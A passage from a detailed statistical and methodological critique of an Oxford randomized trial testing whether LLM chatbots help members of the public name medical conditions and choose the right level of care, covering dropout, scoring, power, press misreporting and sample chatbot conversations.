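With a 35-point gap in experience and a 10-point difference in effect, the error would be 3.5 points. To eliminate the control group's lead of at least 12.5 points in naming conditions, the difference in effect would have to be about 36 points, with newcomers benefiting more, which is hard to believe. An error of 3 or 4 points would matter more for dispositions, where the arms scored about the same. If practice helps, the trial may have slightly overstated how well chatbots would work for the general public.

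Age may be another weak point. Prolific's ready-made sample puts everyone aged 55 and over in one bracket, so a study could fill it with people in their late fifties and include hardly anyone over 80. If the Oxford team used the same brackets, the trial may provide little evidence about the oldest patients, who have more illness and often less practice with computers.

### Dividing people among the arms

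The researchers used the same four traits to choose a sample that resembles the public and, in a separate step, to assign its members to arms. Sampling affects whether the results apply to other people, and assignment affects whether the arms are comparable.

In stratified random assignment, the researchers sort people into subgroups, or strata, and randomize within each one. Suppose 40 women aged 25 to 34 with degrees join the trial. Chance alone might put 15 of them in the control group and five in the GPT-4o arm. Stratification keeps the split close to ten in each of the four arms but still assigns each woman at random. If graduates are better at recognizing illnesses, this keeps any arm from gaining much of an advantage by having more of them. Randomization balances unmeasured traits, such as having a nurse in the family, only on average.

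According to dhart31, Prolific's software assigned participants to groups and the researchers could not influence the assignments, so no one could steer promising participants towards a particular group.

The team originally planned for exactly 300 people in each arm to respond to two scenarios each, giving 600 responses per arm and 2,400 in all. They later changed the stopping rule and recruited until each arm had 600 responses, with at most two per person. Some people gave only one response, so the arms needed more than 300 participants.

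If everyone in the final count gave one or two responses, an arm with *n* people and 600 responses had 600 − *n* people who gave two and 2*n* − 600 who gave one.

| Arm | People | Gave two responses | Gave one response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 340 | 260 | 80 |
| Llama 3 | 343 | 257 | 86 |
| Command R+ | 314 | 286 | 28 |
| Control | 301 | 299 | 2 |

Two press accounts describe this differently. The journal's press release, published by Nature Asia, states that participants "were each given ten different medical scenarios". That would have produced 12,980 responses, more than five times the real number. There were ten scenarios in the whole trial, and each person saw at most two of them. heise online errs in the other direction by giving each person one scenario, which would have produced only 1,298 responses. (Two answers from the same person are not fully independent, which affects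 the statistical analysis.)

The new stopping rule depended only on the number of responses, so it gave the team no opportunity to stop when they liked the results. Changing a stopping rule can be a serious problem if researchers keep checking the results and stop for that reason.

In the last column of the table, 194 of the 196 people who gave a single response were in the chatbot arms. The cause was probably technical, since a chatbot can fail to reply and the control group didn't use one. But some people may have found the first conversation tedious and skipped the second.

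### People who left

Another 493 people started the study but did not finish it. Of these, 392 left during the opening questionnaire, before they had seen a chatbot or been told to use their own sources. They could not have left because of what their arm required, so their departure should not have made the arms less comparable. It may, however, have made the sample less representative of the public, because people who abandon a questionnaire probably differ from those who complete it.

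The other 101 left during the main task, and these losses are more worrying. If the least confident participants had left because the chatbots frustrated them, those who stayed would have been unusually capable, and scores in the chatbot arms would have been too high.

The dropout rate for each arm is the number who left during the task divided by the number who began it.

| Arm | Began the task | Left during it | Dropout rate |
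|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 366 | 26 | 7.1% |
| Llama 3 | 373 | 30 | 8.0% |
| Command R+ | 339 | 25 | 7.4% |
| Control | 321 | 20 | 6.2% |

(dhart31's own flow chart shows only 805 people completing the study, because it subtracts the losses from 1,298, a total that already excludes them.)

The researchers compared these rates with a chi-square test, which is based on the assumption that the arm made no difference to whether people left. Since 7.2% of everyone who began the task dropped out, about 23 of the 321 controls should have left, and 20 did. For each arm, the test squares the gap between the expected and actual numbers of dropouts, then divides the result by the expected number. It does the same for the people who stayed and adds everything up. A large total means the arms differ by more than chance would easily explain.

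These counts give a total of about 0.87, which corresponds to a *P* value of 0.83. If the arm had no influence on dropping out, differences at least this large would occur by chance 83% of the time. dhart31 reports slightly different figures, 0.948 and 0.814, which lead to the same conclusion.

The test compares how many people left each arm, but not who they were, so one arm could have lost its weakest members and another its busiest at the same rate. It also excludes people who completed only one of the two scenarios, which is where the arms differed most.

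One way to judge whether this matters is to ask how well the missing people would have had to do to change the result. The Llama 3 arm lost the most. Its 30 dropouts would have given up to 60 responses, and its 86 single responders could have given 86 more, which makes 146 missing responses. Chatbot users named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases, or 207 out of 600. If the missing responses had been right at a rate *r*, the arm's score would have been

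(207 + 146*r*) / 746.

One chatbot arm would have matched the control group's 47.0% only if about 98% of the answers from its missing participants had been correct. The other two chatbot arms would have fallen short even if all of those answers had been correct. Missing participants therefore can't explain the control group's lead in naming conditions.

The finding on dispositions is less certain. Participants in every arm chose the correct disposition about 43% of the time, according to heise online. If 60% of the missing Llama 3 responses had been correct, that arm would have scored about 46%, a small benefit that would not appear in the published figures.

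### Replacing people after a technical fault

The most serious disruption affected the GPT-4o arm, where some requests to the LLMs timed out and caused further failures across the platform. The researchers paid the 98 people affected and recruited replacements. They also replaced 13 people because of a software error at Prolific.

Replacing people can weaken randomization because the original assignment made the arms comparable as whole groups. *Individual Participant Data (IPD) Meta-analyses of Randomised Controlled Trials* explains that only an intention-to-treat analysis, which counts every randomized person in the arm they were first assigned to, can guarantee an unbiased comparison. It gives the example of a set of chemotherapy trials for soft tissue sarcoma, a type of cancer. Among the patients in the original analyses, chemotherapy appeared to reduce the rate of death by 15%. After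 researchers restored as many of the excluded patients as they could, the reduction was 10% and the evidence for any benefit was weaker.

In the Oxford trial, the risk of bias depends on whom the fault affected. If it affected everyone online at the time, the people removed were probably much like the rest. If long conversations were more likely to time out, the researchers would have removed some of the most thorough users and replaced them with more typical ones. The replacements also joined later. If they went straight into the GPT-4o arm, they were not randomly assigned, although matching on the four traits would have limited the differences.

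A strict intention-to-treat analysis would have kept the 98 people and counted their failed conversations in the results. That would make sense for a health service deciding whether to buy a particular product, since patients can't use a chatbot that doesn't reply. But the Oxford team wanted to know whether an LLM's advice helps people, and people who received no advice provide little evidence on that. Replacing the 98 was reasonable, though publishing the results with and without any responses they gave would have been useful.

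The fault is unlikely to explain the main result. If all 98 replacements joined the GPT-4o arm, they made up 29% of it. To account for a 12.5-point deficit in naming conditions, the people they replaced would have had to score about 43 points higher than the replacements did. Users of the other two LLMs also did worse than the control group, and dhart31 reports no comparable replacements in those arms.

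### What the team registered in advance

According to dhart31, the team specified its primary analyses before collecting data. These compared chatbot users with the control group on naming conditions and choosing dispositions. The later study of what went wrong in the conversations and the work with simulated patients (LLMs playing the participant's part) were exploratory. Exploratory findings can be correct, but they need more caution because researchers choose what to look for after the data start to arrive.

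dhart31 is less reliable on where the team registered the plan. The review lists the trial's registration number as OII_CIA_23_096, but that is the project number from an Oxford research ethics committee. Ethics approval and preregistration serve different purposes. An ethics committee decides whether a study treats its participants acceptably, for instance by asking for their consent and protecting their data, whereas preregistration puts the planned analysis on record. A study can have either one without the other.

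*COVID-19*, a survey of 514 UK adults recruited through Prolific in 2020, reports its ethics approval and its study plan separately, as researchers normally do. It gives an approval number from an ethics committee at Northumbria University, then links to its predictions and analysis plan on the Open Science Framework, a public website for research records. Under the *CONSORT 2025 statement*, the current guideline for reporting randomized trials, a trial report should give the name of the registry, an identifying number with a web address, and the date of registration.

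According to dhart31, the researchers reported no deviations from their plan but had originally intended to recruit exactly 300 people per arm. If the registered plan contained that number, changing the stopping rule was a deviation, though a fairly harmless one. Checking this would require a dated copy of the plan, not just an ethics approval number.

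## Scoring the answers and comparing the groups

The trial's two main outcomes were the share of its 2,400 responses in which participants named at least one relevant condition and the share in which they chose the disposition the doctors had agreed on.

### What earned a mark

Participants typed the possible conditions in their own words. Amelung and colleagues describe the task as naming conditions that might explain the symptoms or "motivate the decisions they made", which ties the question to the participants' choice of care. Someone who reads the question that way may list only the condition that determined their choice and leave out others they considered.

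One matching condition was enough for an answer to count as correct, so listing more conditions improved a participant's chances. The Decoder reports that chatbot users adopted about 1.33 conditions each, which suggests that most named just one. If controls typically listed more, extra guesses would explain part of their higher score. Their advantage would still be real, since a page of search results may prompt people to consider more illnesses, but it would have to be interpreted differently.

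A disposition counted as correct only if it matched the doctors' choice among the five levels of care, with no partial credit for a close answer. Sending the student with the brain haemorrhage to bed scored zero. So did sending him to an urgent care centre, although somebody there would probably examine him that night and send him on to hospital.

Random guessing would get a fifth of dispositions right but almost no conditions, because there are hundreds of illnesses to choose from. Scores of 44% on dispositions and 34% on conditions therefore don't show that people are better at choosing care than at recognizing illness.

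### Matching misspelled answers

A computer program compared the typed conditions with the doctors' lists, and it had to allow for variations in spelling. According to iamsystem's *Fuzzy Algorithms*, the documentation for a text-matching package, exact matching rarely accepts a wrong term but can miss a right one because of a single character. Fuzzy matching tolerates such differences, so it finds more of the right terms but can also accept some wrong ones.

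The Oxford program reportedly accepted an answer if it differed from a listed condition by no more than 20% of its characters. A common way to measure this difference is to count the fewest single-character edits (insertions, deletions or substitutions) needed to turn one phrase into the other, then divide by the length of the longer phrase. The examples below apply this method to invented answers.

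| Typed answer | Listed condition | Difference | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| anemia | anaemia | 1/7 = 14% | Rightly accepted |
| subaracnoid hemorrage | subarachnoid haemorrhage | 3/24 = 12.5% | Rightly accepted |
| hyperglycaemia | hypoglycaemia | 2/14 = 14% | Wrongly accepted |
| bleeding on the brain | subarachnoid haemorrhage | Far above 20% | Rejected, though roughly right |

The third answer means high blood sugar and the listed condition means low blood sugar, so the program would accept the opposite illness as correct. The fourth answer would be marked wrong unless the list also contained everyday names. Short names must be spelled exactly, because one wrong letter in "flu" is a difference of 33%.

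Errors like these matter less when the same program marks every arm. Suppose it recognizes a fraction *a* of the right answers and wrongly accepts a fraction *b* of the wrong ones. A group whose true score is *p* then receives *ap* + *b*(1 − *p*), and the measured difference between two groups is

(*a* − *b*)(*p*₁ − *p*₂).

Scoring errors make the gap between two groups look smaller than it is if the error rates are the same in both groups. For example, if the program recognized 90% of right answers and accepted 2% of wrong ones in each group, a true gap of 14.2 percentage points would appear as 12.5.

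Unequal error rates could create a gap between the groups, for instance if one group used more everyday language, but they are unlikely to explain this one. If both groups really named a relevant condition 47% of the time, the program would have had to miss 27% of the right answers in the best chatbot arm and none in the control group to bring that arm down to 34.5%. So many misses would be particularly surprising because chatbot users had the medical names in front of them to copy.

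### The scores

| Outcome | Best of the three chatbot arms | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 34.5% | 47.0% |
| Chose the agreed disposition | 44.2% | About 43% |

Each chatbot figure is the highest score of any chatbot arm, which is why the published results include the words "at most". Science News gives 35% as the chatbot users' average for conditions, which is slightly too high.

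With 600 responses in each arm, the best chatbot arm named a relevant condition 207 times and the control group 282 times. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much chance would typically move it, is

√(0.345 × 0.655/600 + 0.470 × 0.530/600) = 0.028,

or 2.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the observed difference, so the control group's lead was 12.5 points with an interval from 7 to 18. The *P* value was below 0.001 for each of the three chatbots. The researchers made six main comparisons (three chatbots on two outcomes), which raises the odds of a false alarm somewhere, but these results would survive even a strict correction for that.

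For dispositions, however, the reported *P* values for the comparisons with the control group were 0.683 for GPT-4o, 0.560 for Llama 3 and 0.861 for Command R+. With 600 responses per arm, those values correspond to gaps of 7, 10 and 3 right answers. The largest gap is 1.7 percentage points, and chance alone would often produce gaps of that size.

### Odds are not likelihood

The control group's odds of identifying the correct conditions were 1.76 times those of chatbot users. VentureBeat reported this as the control group being "76% more likely to identify the correct conditions", which confuses a ratio of odds with a ratio of probabilities.

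The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Controls named a relevant condition in 47% of responses and failed in 53%, so their odds were 0.47/0.53 = 0.887. An odds ratio of 1.76 means that these odds were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, whose odds must therefore have been 0.887/1.76 = 0.504. Converting back to a percentage gives

0.504 / (1 + 0.504) = 33.5%

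for the three chatbot arms combined. The ratio of the two percentages, called the risk ratio, is 47.0/33.5, or about 1.4. Controls were thus about 40% more likely to name a relevant condition, a lead of 13.5 percentage points. For VentureBeat's sentence to be true, chatbot users would have had to score about 27%.

People often read an odds ratio as a risk ratio because the two are nearly equal when an event is rare. If only 4.7% of controls had succeeded, an odds ratio of 1.76 would have meant a risk ratio of about 1.7. The two ratios differ much more at the control group's actual success rate of 47%.

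If the three chatbot arms averaged 33.5% on identifying conditions and none exceeded 34.5%, the lowest cannot have been much below 31.5%, so participants did about equally badly whichever chatbot they used.

### What "no better than the control group" means

The news release on Scimex gives the chatbot users' scores on both outcomes and calls them "no better than the control group". This is literally true, but most readers will take it to mean "about the same", which is wrong for conditions, where the control group scored clearly higher.

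Bean and colleagues use the same phrase in their summary, under the statement that people are "better off not using chatbots". The trial supports that stronger statement for naming conditions but not for choosing care, where the researchers found no detectable difference. The subheading of the university's announcement, in which Bean and colleagues call chatbots less helpful than search engines, has the same weakness. Payne's account for Gavi is the clearest because it separates the outcomes: chatbot users were less likely to identify the condition and no better at deciding where to seek help.

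It may seem odd that controls recognized more illnesses but didn't choose better care. Simple arithmetic makes it less so. Suppose that recognizing the illness raises a person's chance of choosing the right disposition by 20 percentage points. Controls recognized it about 13.5 points more often, so their expected advantage in dispositions would be

0.135 × 20 = 2.7 points.

The trial was too small to detect an advantage of that size, and the chatbots could have offset it by giving slightly better advice about urgency.

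### How large a difference the trial could miss

A *P* value of 0.56 means that the data would be unsurprising if the two groups were equal. The same data may be equally unsurprising if one group is a few points better, so the *P* value doesn't show that the groups are equal.

The usual way to express this is statistical power, the probability that a trial detects a difference of a given size if it exists. With about 43% of dispositions right and 600 responses in each arm, the standard error of a difference is

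√(2 × 0.43 × 0.57/600) = 0.0286,

or 2.86 points. To reach the conventional threshold for significance, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors, or 5.6 points. A true difference of exactly 5.6 points would pass only half the time, since chance is as likely to shrink it as to enlarge it. For an 80% probability of passing, the true difference has to be larger by another 0.84 standard errors:

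(1.96 + 0.84) × 2.86 = 8.0 points.

| True difference in dispositions | Probability of detecting it |
|---|---|
| 3 points | 18% |
| 5 points | 42% |
| 8 points | 80% |
| 10 points | 94% |

The trial would more likely than not have failed to detect a five-percentage-point change, in either direction, in the share of people a chatbot sent to the right place. An increase of that size would be useful to a health service. Llama 3's users differed from the control group by 1.7 points. If they did better, the 95% interval runs from about 4 points worse than the controls to about 7 points better.

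Combining the three chatbot arms into one group of 1,800 responses would reduce the detectable difference to about 6.5 points. Combining them makes sense only if the chatbots have similar effects, and a smaller but still worthwhile benefit or worrying harm could still go undetected.

To show that chatbots and usual sources are practically equal, researchers must decide beforehand the largest difference they would ignore, then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. With a margin of 5 points and no true difference, a trial would need about 2,100 responses in each arm to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence. The Oxford trial had less than a third of that. It was designed to find out whether chatbots help, and it can rule out a large benefit in choosing care.

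*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial in Kenya, reports such a result well. It compared clinical officers with and without an LLM's assistance and counted how often their patients' treatment failed within 14 days. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.08. Treatment failed in only about 2% of cases, so the odds ratio is close to a risk ratio, and the interval runs from roughly a 45% reduction in failures to an 8% increase. The trial's report concludes that the LLM did not reduce treatment failure and that any benefit "is probably modest". A similar sentence about dispositions would have been more informative than "no better".

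### Responses that are not independent

The calculations so far have treated 600 responses as independent, which is not quite right because most participants gave two. A nurse who recognizes gallstones will probably recognize anaemia too, so her second answer adds less information than a different participant's would.

The 1,298 participants gave about 1.85 responses each. If *m* is the average number of responses per person and *ρ* is the correlation between two responses from the same person, *n* responses carry roughly as much information as

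*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

independent ones. A correlation of 0 means that knowing one answer tells you nothing about the other, and a correlation of 1 means that the second answer adds nothing. With a correlation of 0.2, chosen here only for illustration, 600 responses would be worth

600 / (1 + 0.85 × 0.2) = 513.

The difference in dispositions that the trial could detect with 80% power would rise from 8.0 to about 8.7 points.

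The researchers seem to have made little or no allowance for this. Their 95% interval for the odds ratio on conditions was 1.45 to 2.13, and treating all 2,400 responses as independent gives almost the same interval, 1.46 to 2.12. The omission does not undermine the main finding. Even if every second answer had added no information, the standard error for conditions would have grown only from 2.8 to 3.8 points, and the 12.5-point lead would still have been more than three times the standard error. For dispositions, allowing for this would only have widened intervals that were already too wide to settle the question.

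Clustering by person has little effect here because each person contributed so few responses. In the Kenyan trial, 103 clinical officers saw 9,691 patients, or about 94 each. With groups that large, a correlation of 0.01 between patients of the same officer would nearly halve the effective sample size.

Responses also cluster by scenario. Each arm gave about 60 responses to each of the ten cases, too few to compare arms reliably on a single case. The standard error of such a comparison is about 9 points, and a true difference would have to be about 25 points for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If GPT-4o's users did 12 points better than controls on the headache case and 12 points worse on the gallstones case, both results could easily be chance.

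Across all ten cases, the importance of this clustering depends on what the reader wants to know. For these particular cases, the 7-to-18-point interval on conditions is about right. If a chatbot's effect varied between illnesses with a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error for illnesses in general would be

√(2.8² + 15²/10) = 5.5 points,

and the interval would widen to between about 2 and 23 points. The control group would probably still do better on a fresh set of cases, but the size of its lead would be much less certain. For dispositions, the same variation would widen the interval to about 11 points on either side.

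### Dangerous illnesses and underestimated urgency

Controls also did better at naming the doctors' red-flag conditions, the serious illnesses to rule out first. The reported ratio was 1.57, with a 95% interval from 1.28 to 1.92.

The 1.57 is probably another odds ratio, so it shouldn't be read as "57% more likely". For example, if controls had named a red-flag condition in 30% of responses, an odds ratio of 1.57 would put chatbot users at about 21%, making controls about 40% more likely to name one. Chatbot users were less likely to name these life-threatening illnesses, so the control group's lead did not come only from naming minor complaints.

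Chatbot users and controls both tended to underestimate urgency, but chatbot users did not choose less urgent care than controls. To compare the arms, the researchers used the Mann–Whitney test, which takes into account the order of the five urgency levels, not just whether each answer was right. The test pairs every response from one arm with every response from another, which makes 360,000 pairs for two arms of 600. It then calculates the percentage of pairs in which the first response is more urgent, counting ties as half. If the arms are alike, this percentage should be close to 50%. Users of GPT-4o and Llama 3 leaned towards more urgent care than controls did, but the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

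One possible explanation is that chatbots often recommend seeing a doctor whatever the symptoms. That advice can persuade someone to book an appointment instead of staying at home, without making them think of a dangerous illness. It helps less with choosing between the higher levels of care. In a conversation that Amelung and colleagues reproduce, the participant with the new mother's case asked whether the situation was urgent. The chatbot advised contacting a healthcare provider or visiting an urgent care clinic, which are different levels on the trial's scale.

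The direction of the errors matters because two groups can be equally accurate while one makes more dangerous errors. For example, in two groups of 100 people who need the emergency department, 43 in each could choose it. In the first group, 50 of the others might choose something less urgent and seven might call an ambulance. In the second, 20 might choose something less urgent and 37 might call an ambulance. Both groups would score 43%, but the first would have 30 more seriously ill people choosing care that isn't urgent enough, and the second would make 30 more ambulance calls. The trial found no sign of a difference this large between chatbot users and controls.

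## Finding where correct information was lost

The Decoder breaks down the results of the model-alone test, in which each LLM received the full text of the scenarios.

| LLM, tested alone | Named a relevant condition | Chose the agreed disposition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% |

All three LLMs were good at identifying conditions, but none reliably chose the right level of care. Llama 3 had the best results on conditions, missing fewer than one case in a hundred, but the worst on level of care, which it got wrong more than half the time.

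These weak disposition scores limited how much the chatbots could help. The control group chose the right disposition about 43% of the time. Someone who pasted the whole scenario into Llama 3 and followed its advice would have been right 48.8% of the time, and a trial of this size had only about an even chance of detecting a difference that small. The lack of improvement among Llama 3's users is therefore weak evidence of how well they communicated with it. GPT-4o's users had more to gain, because its own score was almost 22 points above the control group's, but they gained almost none of this. No group of chatbot users scored above 44.2%.

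### From the full text to the final answer

The researchers could trace the loss more closely for conditions by checking which ones came up in the conversations. GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when given the full text. It suggested one in 65.7% of its conversations with participants, according to VentureBeat, and at most 34.5% of those participants' final answers included one. The rate fell by 29 percentage points at the first step and by at least 31 at the second.

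With 600 conversations, these percentages mean that GPT-4o suggested a relevant condition about 394 times and participants named one at most 207 times. So in at least 187 conversations, the participant had a correct suggestion on the screen and did not submit it. The different LLMs had similar rates, naming a correct condition in 65% to 73% of conversations, according to heise online.

The first drop can't be due to a lack of medical knowledge, because GPT-4o had recognized nearly all of the same cases from the full text. The obvious cause is that participants left out symptoms. Another possible cause is that some participants asked only what to do, which GPT-4o could answer without naming an illness.

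Giving the chatbot facts gradually may also matter. Mahdi told Science News that people tend to give out information slowly. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), a Google study of health chatbots, cites research in which LLMs performed much worse when they received information over several turns than when they had it all at the start. A participant could therefore have supplied every fact and still received a worse answer than one would expect from the model-alone test.

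Users' difficulty in providing context can't explain the trial's whole gap, although Sayres and colleagues attribute all of it to that difficulty. The second drop happened after the right condition had already come up. Missing facts could have contributed to this drop indirectly, since a vague description may produce a longer list of possibilities, but something also went wrong between the chatbot's reply and the participant's answer.

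A rough calculation shows how much each drop matters. At most 34.5/65.7, or 52.5%, of the conversations that contained a relevant condition led to a correct answer. Suppose GPT-4o had asked better questions and suggested a relevant condition as often as it did with the full text, while participants used its suggestions at the same rate as before. The share of correct answers would then have been at most

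0.947 × 0.525 = 49.7%,

which is barely above the control group's 47.0%. Now suppose that the conversations had stayed the same but participants had submitted every condition GPT-4o suggested. They would have been right at least 65.7% of the time. This second figure benefits from the trial's marking, which did not penalize wrong guesses. Even so, better questions alone might not have put chatbot users far ahead of people with a search engine, unless the extra facts also made the replies clearer.

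### Choosing among the suggestions

Most of the conditions the LLMs suggested were wrong, so carelessness with good advice is unlikely to fully explain participants' errors. According to dhart31's review, the LLMs suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct. The Decoder gives matching averages and reports that about a third of the conditions participants chose were correct.

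Picking one of the chatbot's suggestions at random would have given a correct answer roughly 34% of the time, which is very close to how the chatbot users did. As a group, participants were hardly better than chance at telling the chatbots' good suggestions from the bad ones. This doesn't prove that they were guessing, and some may have had sensible reasons for rejecting a correct suggestion. For example, someone who had just read that the student was drinking on a night out might well think a hangover more likely than a brain haemorrhage.

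(The 38.7% may be a little too high. With 1.33 conditions per answer, it implies about 0.51 correct conditions per answer, although at most 34.5% of answers contained any. Each successful answer would then have included about 1.5 correct conditions, which is possible but seems like a lot. A third would fit more easily, and would make participants no better than chance.)

In the conversation about the exhausted new mother, which Amelung and colleagues reproduce, the chatbot first raised angina and a heart attack, then listed four other possible causes, including anaemia. If anaemia was the right answer, this conversation counts as one in which the LLM suggested a relevant condition. Yet the participant had to choose from six possibilities with no indication of which was most likely. Bean and colleagues describe this as one of the three main problems they found: replies often mixed good and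 bad information, and users struggled to tell them apart.

### What went wrong in individual conversations

The researchers also read 30 of the conversations. Nature Asia reports that participants often gave the LLM incomplete or incorrect information, and that the LLMs sometimes produced misleading or incorrect information. According to dhart31, one LLM error involved US phone numbers and "triple zero", Australia's emergency number. Neither helps someone in Britain, where the emergency number is 999.

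The Star reported that about half of the mistakes appeared to result from user error. If that estimate comes from the same 30 conversations, it is imprecise, because even in a random sample, 15 out of 30 would be compatible with a true share from about a third to two thirds. Calling a mistake "user error" also involves judging who should have done what, and the best-known example is less clear-cut than it seems.

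One participant with the gallstones scenario told Command R+ about "severe stomach pains lasting up to an hour" that could cause vomiting and seemed to coincide with a takeaway. Command R+ suggested indigestion, which the participant gave as their answer. VentureBeat says the message left out the location, severity and frequency of the pain.

Of the details the participant left out, the location of the pain would probably have helped most. Gallstones usually cause pain in the upper abdomen, often under the ribs on the right, whereas people use "stomach" for almost anywhere between the ribs and the hips. The frequency would have helped too, because repeated attacks are harder to blame on one bad meal. Even without these details, the participant described severe pain that lasted up to an hour, came on after rich food and caused vomiting. That is a fairly typical description of gallstones, and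 a doctor who heard it would at least have asked where it hurt. Command R+ settled on a harmless explanation without asking for the missing details.

Two participants with the scenario of the student with the brain haemorrhage described similar symptoms to GPT-4o but got different advice. Both reported a bad headache, a stiff neck and pain or discomfort from light. GPT-4o advised the one who called it "a terrible headache" to rest in a dark room. The other wrote "I have suddenly developed the worst headache ever", repeated that it had come on suddenly, and asked what to do. GPT-4o told this participant to go to the emergency room or call emergency services, because the cause could be meningitis or a brain haemorrhage.

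Bean told The New York Times, in an article that The Star republished, that "Very, very small words make very big differences." Those few words mattered medically. They included the sudden start, which points to a haemorrhage rather than a migraine, and doctors learn to worry when a patient describes the worst headache of their life. GPT-4o was right to treat the second message as more alarming, but its reply to the first was a mistake, because those symptoms can also mean meningitis, however the headache began.

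Mahdi told Science News that nobody knows why the change in description altered the advice so much. The wording may have been only part of the cause, because chatbots normally choose their words partly at random and can reply differently to the same message. One pair of conversations can't separate this randomness from the effect of the wording. Sending each message to GPT-4o a hundred times would separate them by showing how often each one led to advice to seek emergency care.

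### Who should supply the missing facts

Ute Schmid objected in heise online that people with expertise probably wrote the model-alone queries. If they did, the first drop, from 94.7% to 65.7%, partly reflects the difference between an expert's description and a layperson's.

The objection matters less for the other findings. It can't explain why participants failed to use correct suggestions, or why the control group did better at naming conditions. It also makes the LLMs' disposition scores look worse, because they averaged only 56.3% even with a description that doctors prepared.

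An expert description can help by using clinical language or by including the right facts, and the fall in GPT-4o's score doesn't show how much each contributes. Giving the LLMs every fact in a layperson's words would show how much the language matters.

Schmid attributes the errors mainly to users' inexperience in framing queries and their lack of basic medical knowledge, according to *Health advice from a chatbot?*, a news item from bidt, the German research institute where Schmid is a director. Bean puts more of the responsibility on the chatbots. He told The New York Times, in the article that The Star republished, that users should not necessarily have to craft the perfect question, and that chatbots should ask follow-up questions as doctors do. The disagreement is partly one of emphasis, because Schmid also favours specialized chatbots that have passed quality checks.

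Bean's position is the more practical one for people with a new symptom. Someone who doesn't know that a headache is more dangerous when it starts suddenly has no reason to mention it, and can't learn every such fact in advance. Doctors deal with this by taking a history, asking in a planned way about the symptoms and the patient's past health. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most tests of medical LLMs leave out this step. It cites an older study of 80 new outpatients, in which doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and history alone matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

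People may also tell a chatbot less than they would tell a doctor. The University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people wrote reports of an unusual headache or flu-like symptoms. The researchers led some to believe that a doctor would read the report and others that an AI chatbot would. The reports for the chatbot were less suitable for judging urgency and averaged 228.7 characters, compared with 255.6 for the doctor. They were also worse among participants who had the symptoms at the time. Reports that are about a tenth shorter would not by themselves explain a 29-point drop, but the experiment suggests that people leave things out for reasons besides a lack of medical knowledge.

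Sayres and colleagues found little sign that people would tire of a chatbot's questions and give up, a possible drawback of Bean's proposal. They built a chatbot that asks for missing details and compared it with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the Google model it was based on. In the final study, 130 people used both chatbots for their own health questions, in random order and without knowing which was which. They rated the questioning chatbot more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to their concerns.

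The questioning chatbot also showed its best answer so far in a column beside the conversation. That might help with the second drop as well as the first, because users would not have to collect suggestions from several replies. However, the study measured what people thought of the chatbots. It can't show whether participants reached better conclusions, because they brought their own health problems, for which there was no agreed answer.

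### Twelve conversations rated by experts

Amelung and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on the trial, closely examined twelve of its conversations. They selected from the longest conversations in two scenarios. For each LLM and scenario, they took one conversation after which the participant chose the right level of care and one after which the participant did not.

Two experts rated the LLMs with an instrument designed for assessing how applicants to medical school deal with patients. It covers four qualities:

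- sensitivity, which includes empathy and making the patient feel safe;
- structuring, or organizing the conversation so that the important facts come out;
- non-intrusiveness, which means respecting the patient's choices and involving them;
- non-hostility.

Raters scored each conversation as negative, neutral or positive on each quality. They did not know which LLM the participant had used or whether the participant later chose correctly.

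The LLMs were generally polite, and GPT-4o received a positive rating for non-hostility in all four of its conversations. Results for sensitivity and non-intrusiveness were mixed. Structuring was the main weakness. GPT-4o and Llama 3 received no positive ratings for it in any of their eight conversations. The raters rarely saw an LLM ask targeted questions at the right time, so participants had to work out for themselves which facts mattered and how urgent the problem was.

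One conversation about abdominal pain shows that giving the LLM more facts did not always help. The participant described being curled up in pain, and the LLM replied that the symptoms were likely to be short-lived. The participant then explained that this had been happening for months and had caused vomiting twice in the past week. The LLM called the vomiting a cause for concern and suggested infections, acid reflux or stomach ulcers, but none of its published replies mentions gallstones. The participant asked twice whether they needed to be seen that day, and each time the LLM replied that it could not find any information.

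(Those last replies sound like the output of a program that searches documents. They may have come from Command R+ with its search function switched on, but the excerpt does not identify the LLM.)

In another conversation, the participant first complained of tummy pain. Before suggesting any causes, the LLM asked whether they had eaten something that disagreed with them or had been feeling stressed. When the participant said the pain was bad, lasted up to an hour and followed big meals, the LLM suggested overeating and recommended smaller portions. It then sent an empty reply, and the participant had to bring up seeing a GP. The LLM never asked where the pain was. Follow-up questions help only if they distinguish a serious illness from a minor one, and a chatbot that has already attributed the pain to indigestion may not ask such questions.

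The ratings can't show how common these problems were. Twelve conversations are fewer than 1% of the 1,800, and the longest ones probably overrepresent people who were persistent or who hadn't received a clear answer. The even split between right and wrong choices of care was part of the design, so it doesn't measure success rates. The raters also had to adapt an instrument meant for people. They agreed least about non-hostility, partly because one treated a missing reply as a technical fault and the other as hostile. They settled their differences by discussion. No doctors held the same conversations for comparison, so the ratings measure the LLMs against an ideal that a hurried GP might not meet either.

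## Testing whether exams or simulated patients predict the result

The trial needed 1,298 paid participants and about eight weeks of data collection, so a developer who updates a chatbot every few months can't repeat it for each version. Exam questions and LLM-simulated patients need no participants and can give results within hours. If either could predict how well people would do with a chatbot, many large user trials would be unnecessary.

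The Oxford researchers compared results from medical exam questions and simulated patients with their results from people. According to The Star, Mahdi already suspected that clean, straightforward medical questions were a poor proxy, so the exam comparison also tested his hunch.

### Exam questions about the same illnesses

The exam questions came from MedQA, a public set of multiple-choice questions based on medical licensing exams. According to dhart31, the researchers kept 236 questions on conditions relevant to the ten scenarios. This made the test fairer, because an LLM might know a lot about heart disease but little about gallstones, and an overall exam score would hide the difference.

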